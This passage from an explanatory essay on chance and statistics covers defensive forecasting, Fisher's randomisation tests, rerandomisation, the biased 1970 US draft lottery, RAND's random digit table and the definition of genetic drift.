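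The other way is to treat forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent as practically the same. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, gave the method its name, and Leonid Levin had had the basic idea much earlier. Before each forecast, an imaginary sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. A positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet against it. If y is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the sceptic wins

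S(p) × (y − p).

The stakes must vary continuously with p. The forecaster can then always prevent the sceptic from winning:

- If S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1. The sceptic is betting on rain at a price that leaves no room for profit.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0, for the same reason in reverse.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere between them. Forecast that value, and the sceptic has no bet.

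If the sceptic chooses stakes that would make money from any persistent miscalibration, a forecaster who never loses must be well calibrated. S(p) can be a running total of past errors, with the most weight on forecasts close to p. If forecasts of around 30 per cent have been too low, S is positive near 30 per cent, and the forecaster avoids that range. Perdomo and Recht show that the average error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T. Against the perverse weather, the forecasts hover on either side of 50 per cent and it rains on about half the days.

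The outcomes then look, by the chosen standard, as if the forecaster's probabilities had generated them, even if an opponent picked every outcome after hearing the forecast. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that the source involves chance, or that the forecaster understands it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* objects that such methods often settle on base rates and so tell people little about particular days. This objection is fair, but a forecaster can reduce the problem by keeping separate records for different circumstances, such as the two towns in the table.

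### New conditions and interventions

A record of calibrated forecasts describes only the past, and Perdomo and Recht stress that no statistic of past outcomes can determine whether the next ones will be similar. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* offers some reassurance with a counting argument. If a method's forecasts are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a large population of cases, at most 0.4 per cent of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. Good records are therefore rarely misleading, as long as past and future cases belong to the same population and the past ones are a fair sample of it.

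This argument no longer applies if conditions change. The estate agent's ranges carry no guarantee in another town, where the formula may make larger errors. Statisticians can restore the guarantee in some cases. For example, if the other town has more large houses but each kind of house sells for the same price in both towns, the agent can give more weight to past sales of the kinds that are common there. Vovk mentions *weighted exchangeability* as the assumption that suits this situation. The agent still has to know how the mix of houses differs and assume that prices for each kind are the same.

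Defensive forecasting doesn't assume that conditions are stable, but it corrects errors only after making them, and it requires data on the outcomes. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't check its forecasts for the people it turns away.

Questions about what would happen if someone intervened are harder still. Vovk and Shen come close to them in discussing forecasting systems, which must supply forecasts even for pasts that never occurred. To find out what a forecaster would have said after a different past, we would have to replace an actual outcome with another and see what forecasts and outcomes followed. Vovk and Shen compare this with the "local surgeries" in Judea Pearl's theory of causation and call it philosophically questionable. Their betting definition avoids it by using only the actual forecasts and outcomes, so we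 can't use that definition to work out what would have followed if someone had acted differently.

Two machines print pairs of digits. The first tosses a fair coin to choose the first digit, then copies that digit to make the second. The second machine tosses a hidden coin and copies the result into both places. Both print 00 half the time and 11 half the time, and each pair is independent of the others. Any forecast of an undisturbed pair that is calibrated for one machine is therefore calibrated for the other, and no test of their undisturbed output can distinguish them. But if someone reaches in and sets the first digit to 1, the first machine will print 11, while the second will print 10 or 11 with equal probability. To predict this, we would need to know how the machines work or to have tried setting the digit ourselves.

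## Random sampling, randomised experiments and genetic drift

To find out what setting a digit does, someone has to set it on some occasions, leave it alone on others and compare the results. Medical researchers do much the same when they treat some patients and not others. They usually pick the patients to treat at random, just as pollsters pick the people they question. "Random" could here describe either the selection or the group it produces.

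Suppose that half the adults in a town are women. A pollster who draws 100 adults by lot will get at least 60 women about 3 per cent of the time. Another pollster, who picks 50 women and 50 men by hand to match the town's mix of ages and jobs, will get a group much more like the town. Statisticians call only the first group a random sample, because it was drawn by lot, even if it is lopsided. Experiments show most clearly why they care about the method.

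### Fisher's argument

According to *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization* (Zhao 2022), Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow were probably the first to randomise an experiment, in an 1884 study of how small a difference in weight people can feel. Fisher later explained why randomisation works, using the example of a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first.

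The lady knows that four of her eight cups had the milk first, and there are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. Fisher (1956) calculates in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* that someone who can't taste the difference has a 1/70 chance of picking the right four. The chance of getting at least three right is 17/70, or 24 per cent, so even one mistake would leave her without good evidence for her claim.

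These figures assume that nothing except chance connects her choices with the right answer. If all the milk-first cups happened to contain sugar, she would group them together whether or not she could taste the order of pouring, and she would then be completely right half the time. Making the cups identical in every other respect is impossible, because the china, the strength of the tea and its temperature always vary a little, and nobody could list all the possible differences. Fisher's solution was to choose the milk-first cups by lot:

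1. Suppose that all these differences are already fixed, and that the woman can't taste the order of pouring. The differences might even make it certain which four cups she will pick.
2. The experimenter now draws lots to decide which four cups get the milk first.
3. Whichever four she is going to pick, the lots have a 1/70 chance of falling on exactly those four.

The probability of complete success is therefore 1/70, however much the cups differ, provided that nobody treats the two groups differently afterwards. All the chance in the argument comes from the experimenter's drawing of lots, and the woman's choice can be completely predictable.

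The same reasoning applies to measurements. A gardener has eight tomato plants, four in the sun and four in the shade, and draws lots to decide which four will get a fertiliser. The fertilised plants yield 12 and 11 kilograms in the sun and 4 and 3 in the shade. The others yield 10 and 9 in the sun and 2 and 1 in the shade, so the fertilised plants yield 2 kilograms more on average.

If the fertiliser has no effect, each plant would have produced the same yield without it, and the lots picked one of 70 equally probable groups of four. The group they picked has a total yield of 30 kilograms. Only the 17 groups with three or four plants from the sun have a higher total. The probability of a total of at least 30 is therefore 18/70, or 26 per cent, which gives the gardener little reason to credit the fertiliser.

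This is a *randomisation test*. It requires only that the lots were fair, not that the yields vary by chance or that the plants are typical of tomato plants.

Suppose instead that the gardener had drawn lots to choose two plants in the sun and two in the shade. There are 36 ways of doing this, and only the actual one gives a total as high as 30. The plants, the yields and the choice of plants to fertilise are the same as before, but the probability is now 1/36, or 2.8 per cent. The test depends on what else the procedure could have produced, and nobody could learn that from the result alone.

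The gardener who drew four plants from all eight can see that two of them were in the sun, so it can seem perverse not to compare the result only with other draws that also put two plants in the sun. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, lists whether to restrict the comparison in this way as one of two questions about randomisation that Fisher did not adequately address. The other is what to do when the lots produce an obviously bad arrangement.

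### The bad draw

Suppose researchers have 20 patients, ten men and ten women, and choose ten by lot for treatment. In about 2.3 per cent of the 184,756 possible draws, eight or more of the treated patients are the same sex. Say the draw gives eight women and two men. If women score 10 points higher than men on the measure of recovery, with or without treatment, the treated group will average 6 points more than the untreated group even if the treatment is useless.

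Patients also differ in age, weight and other characteristics. Morgan and Rubin (2012) calculate in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* that with ten independent characteristics, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will differ significantly between the groups at the 5 per cent level.

The researchers could keep the draw. Over all possible draws, the differences due to sex average out to zero, and the significance test already allows for the unlucky ones. Anyone who redraws on a whim loses this guarantee, because nobody can say which draws they would have accepted. But the guarantee applies to the procedure, and a reader interested in the treatment can see that this particular draw favoured it. To correct for this, the researchers can compare women with women and men with men, but they have only two untreated women and two treated men. If scores vary equally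 in all four groups, the standard error is 25 per cent larger than it would have been with five people in each.

Fisher does not seem to have believed that an experimenter should keep every randomly drawn design. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician Leonard Savage recalled a 1952 conversation with him about *Latin squares*, which agricultural researchers use to lay out plots in a field so that each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column. In a *Knut Vik square*, each row repeats the one above it, shifted two places along: ABCDE, DEABC, BCDEA, EABCD, CDEAB. About one in 672 five-by-five Latin squares has a pattern of this kind. Savage asked Fisher what he would do if he drew a Knut Vik square at random. Fisher said that he thought he would draw again, and that ideally a theory would exclude regular squares from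 the start.

A Knut Vik square spreads each treatment very evenly over the field. Speed explains that this makes the comparisons more precise than usual, but the design is open to objection because the standard formula then overestimates their error. With a diagonal square, whose rows shift one place at a time, the formula underestimates the error. William Gosset, who published as "Student", defended another systematic layout because he thought the extra precision was worth more than a strictly valid estimate of error, and Speed thinks he was right.

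Savage drew a more radical conclusion from Fisher's answer. He argued that the probabilities of the lottery would apply if a machine drew the square and ran the experiment without anyone knowing which square it had drawn. But the experimenter does know, and should tell the readers. Another participant in the discussion, E. D. van Rest, replied that we should randomise only where we lack knowledge. Once we recognise that some animals are old and others young, we should divide each class between the groups. On this view, Fisher rejected the regular square because he recognised, after the draw, a classification he should have dealt with beforehand. This explains Fisher's answer, but experimenters can't use it to decide which features to look for.

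### Redrawing by a rule

Morgan and Rubin also quote Fisher in favour of redrawing. The statistician William Cochran told Rubin that he had once asked Fisher about a bad draw, and that Fisher had replied, "Of course, if the experiment had not been started, I would rerandomize." Morgan and Rubin's own proposal, *rerandomisation*, makes redrawing legitimate by having researchers write down beforehand exactly which allocations they will accept. The researchers then draw until they get one of these, and in the randomisation test they compare the result only with other acceptable allocations.

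With the 20 patients, the rule might be to redraw whenever eight or more treated patients are of the same sex. A stricter rule would require five men and five women. About a third of all draws satisfy it, so the researchers would need three attempts on average, and the effect would be the same as drawing five men and five women separately, which statisticians call *blocking*. Blocking is therefore a special case of redrawing by a rule. It is easier for a single characteristic, but redrawing is more useful when there are many. Morgan and Rubin suggest that a trial of blood-pressure drugs could block on sex and rough blood pressure, and use redrawing to balance everything else.

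A common rule combines all the differences between the groups into a single number and accepts a draw if that number is below some threshold. According to *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026), a low threshold gives better balance but takes more draws, while an infinite threshold accepts every draw.

Morgan and Rubin prove that the estimated effect is still correct on average if the groups are of equal size and swapping them never turns an allocation that is acceptable under the rule into an unacceptable one. If the groups are unequal, the estimate can be wrong on average. In their example with three patients, the rule leaves only two possible allocations, and both give an estimated effect of 1/2 when the true average is 1/3.

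The analysis must also account for the rule. Researchers who use the ordinary formulas after redrawing will usually overestimate their error and miss real effects. For example, a gardener who balances sun and shade but then uses the ordinary formulas would report 26 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent.

*Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment* (2025) presents rerandomisation as combining the balance of a deterministic design with the inferences that randomisation allows. But stricter rules for accepting an allocation leave less to chance. If a rule accepts only one division of the patients, and a random draw decides only which half gets the treatment, the test cannot give any result a probability below 1/2. Morgan and Rubin advise care when fewer than about 1,000 allocations remain. This is rarely a problem, since even 30 patients can be split equally in over 100 million ways.

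### The 1970 draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl, one for each possible birthday, to decide the order in which to call men up for military service in 1970. The first date drawn was 14 September, so men born on that day got number 1. In a fair lottery, the numbers for each month should average about 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020) gives the actual averages, taken from the statistician Stephen Fienberg.

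| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

The monthly averages for the first half of the year are all above 183.5, and those for the second half are all below it. Of the 924 ways to choose six months from twelve, only two separate the first half of the year from the second, so the probability of such a split is roughly 1 in 460. Two weeks after the draw, The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported a figure of about one in 500. Tests that use all 366 numbers are more decisive. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, finds a correlation of −0.226 between a date's place in the year and its draft number. A fair lottery would produce a correlation at least this strong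 less than once in 20,000 times. Yet he notes that very little of this pattern is visible in a plot of all the numbers.

The officials' procedure gives an independent reason to expect this pattern, which matters because nobody had chosen these tests in advance and anyone who searches 366 numbers for a pattern will find one. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, reproduces a newspaper account of the procedure. Two officials put the January capsules in a box, added the February ones, pushed the two lots together with a cardboard divider, and continued month by month. The January capsules were mixed this way eleven times and the December ones only once. One of the officials then shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Someone later carried it back down and poured the capsules into the bowl. Nobody stirred them, and most people drew from the top. Fienberg comments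 that one might expect late dates to be drawn early, or early dates if the officials had poured from the other end of the box.

The officials could have learned from the 1940 lottery, when their predecessors poured 9,000 numbers into a bowl in lots of about a hundred. None of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The probability of this in a fair lottery is less than 1 in 10^41.

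A second drawing on the same day in 1969 is harder to interpret. It ordered the letters of the alphabet to rank men with the same birthday. Starr points out that only three of the first thirteen letters drawn came from the first half of the alphabet. A fair draw is at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 1.7 per cent of the time. That is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but without knowing how the officials mixed the letters, bad luck is a perfectly good explanation.

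Even the birthday lottery was a chance process in Eagle's sense. Nobody chose the dates, and luck settled most of the order. But the chances were not equal, so a man born in December could fairly complain whatever number he got. Johnson and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who made the point in testimony he drafted for the US Senate: "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result". He thought it lies in what we know about the process.

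Tukey recommended combining several random devices. If two people each toss a coin and bet on whether the coins match, the bet is fair as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials used tables of random numbers to decide the order in which to load dates into one rotating cylinder and draft numbers into another. They turned the cylinders for an hour, then drew from both. Starr finds no sign of bias in the results.

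### A million random digits

Tables of random numbers also need a source of randomness. The introduction to *A Million Random Digits with 100,000 Normal Deviates* (RAND 2001), first published in 1955, describes how RAND researchers made the best-known table. An electronic circuit counted irregular pulses, about 100,000 a second, and worked like a roulette wheel that spun 3,000 times before giving each number. The first digits showed clear biases, so engineers modified the circuits. The researchers then produced a million digits in May and June 1947 and repeated the tests. The digits were fine just after a careful tune-up, but after the machine had run for a month without adjustment, the imbalance between odd and even digits was larger than chance would easily explain.

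The researchers stopped improving the machine and instead added each digit to the corresponding digit on the previous punched card, keeping only the last digit of the sum, so that 7 and 8 gave 5. This works for the same reason as Tukey's two coins. If 51 per cent of digits are odd, the sum of two independent digits is odd 49.98 per cent of the time.

In the published table, the most common digit, 2, appears 100,641 times and the least common, 9, appears 99,280 times. A perfect source would produce counts at least this uneven about 15 per cent of the time. RAND also divided the table into 20 blocks. Two were more uneven than 90 per cent of truly random blocks should be, and two were more even than 90 per cent should be, which is the expected number in each case. If the researchers had discarded every uneven block, the table would have looked better, but people who used it to simulate chance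 would have seen too few unusual results.

Once the table was published, an experimenter who knew it well could choose a page that gave a convenient allocation. To prevent this, Tukey suggested having several people each name a number and starting at the page given by the sum.

### Does the selection need chance?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eagle raises a general doubt about random sampling. If randomness requires chance, inferences from a "random" sample are invalid unless genuine chance played a part in the selection. But perhaps all that matters is that the sample is representative, in which case random sampling has little to do with randomness.

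A representative sample gives the right answer however it was chosen, but it is hard to know that a sample is representative. A pollster can check its ages and sexes against a census, but not its share of each party's voters, which is what the poll is meant to find out. Of all the possible samples of 1,000 people from a large electorate, about 95 per cent give a party's share to within roughly 3 percentage points. As with a forecaster's record, this counting argument helps only if the sample is a fair one. A sample of people who were easy to reach might well be among the other 5 per cent. If the pollster chose people by lot, every possible sample had the same chance of being drawn, so the Principal Principle supports a credence of 95 per cent, before anyone has seen the sample, that it falls within that margin.

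Random selection can also protect against biases that nobody has thought of. *Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982) argues that a good experiment has many possible allocations that look equally informative but may differ in hidden ways, and that randomising stops those differences from influencing which allocation the experimenter uses. Eagle's point about choosing patients for a trial also applies here. The selection doesn't need genuine chance, but the process that produces it must be independent of whatever might affect the results.

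Some Bayesians have denied that randomising has any value, because an experimenter with definite credences will think some allocation at least as good as every other, so drawing lots can't be an improvement. *A Bayesian Argument in Favor of Randomization* (2022) quotes Savage, a leading Bayesian, as saying that this conclusion follows from applying the theory naively, and that it is wrong. In the 1962 discussion, the statistician David Cox gave him a reason to randomise. An allocation that one expert thinks best may convince nobody else, because other people can't rule out a large bias in it, whereas randomised data are reasonably convincing to everyone. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, argues that even a Bayesian should consider randomisation necessary in some trials that depend on blinding, where patients and doctors must not know who is getting which treatment. A doctor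 who works out the pattern of an allocation can tell which treatment each patient is getting.

These arguments are weaker for small experiments. Savage imagined testing a vitamin on thirty animals that differ in age, colour, fatness, variety, origin, energy and length of hair. Almost any group of fifteen will include nearly all the animals of some kind, so no allocation, random or not, will be very convincing. Cox agreed that randomisation is not much good in a very small single experiment.

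### Genetic drift

Biologists disagree in a similar way about *genetic drift*, the role of chance in changing how common different genes are. Suppose that four green beetles and four brown ones live on an island, and a storm drowns four of the eight regardless of colour. As with the tea cups, 36 of the 70 equally probable sets of survivors contain two beetles of each colour, 32 contain three of one colour and one of the other, and 2 contain only one colour.

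Millstein (2006), in *Discussion of "Four Case Studies on Chance in Evolution"*, defines drift as a process of *indiscriminate sampling*, in which physical differences between organisms do not affect which of them reproduce. In natural selection these differences do affect which organisms reproduce, so the sampling is *discriminate*. Others define drift by its outcome, as a departure from the result expected from selection alone. Suppose that birds on another island see brown beetles more easily, so that on average three of every four survivors are green.

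| Cause of death | Survivors | Drift as a process | Drift as an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storm** | 3 green, 1 brown | Drift | Drift |
| **Storm** | 2 green, 2 brown | Drift | No drift |
| **Birds** | 3 green, 1 brown | No drift, only selection | No drift |
| **Birds** | 2 green, 2 brown | No drift, only selection | Drift |

The definitions disagree in the second and fourth rows. If the storm happens to leave the colours balanced, Millstein would still say that drift took place, much as tossing a fair coin is still a random process when exactly half the tosses land heads. Under the outcome definition, drift also takes place when the birds happen to leave the colours balanced, although colour affected every beetle's chances.

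The outcome definition also depends on the process, because the process determines the expected result. Three green survivors and one brown therefore count as drift after the storm but not after the birds. Millstein shows that selection can also produce aimless fluctuations in the frequency of a gene, which a purely outcome-based definition might count as drift. If a changing environment favours one version of the gene for a few generations and then the other, the frequency of each version can follow exactly the same zigzag as it would under indiscriminate sampling. Her definition seems better for explaining why a population changed, while the outcome definition is useful for measuring how far a population has moved from the result expected under selection.

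Biologists compare many populations because the history of one may not show which process was at work. Millstein discusses Luigi Cavalli-Sforza's studies of blood types in human villages, which Robert Richardson takes as evidence of drift. If half the copies of a gene are of one type, indiscriminate sampling typically changes that share by about 5 percentage points per generation in a village of 50 people, but by only half a point in a population of 5,000. Small villages should therefore come to differ from one another more than large ones do, which selection in different environments gives no reason to expect. As with random mating, the villagers' marriages can have any causes so long as blood type isn't among them.

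Chance can also enter through *genetic draft*, in which a gene with no effect on survival spreads because it happens to sit near a beneficial mutation on the same chromosome. Like drift, draft reduces the genetic variation in a population, so the outcome can look the same. The biologist John Gillespie argues that draft depends less on population size than drift does. If so, comparing large populations with small ones may help to distinguish these two processes as well.
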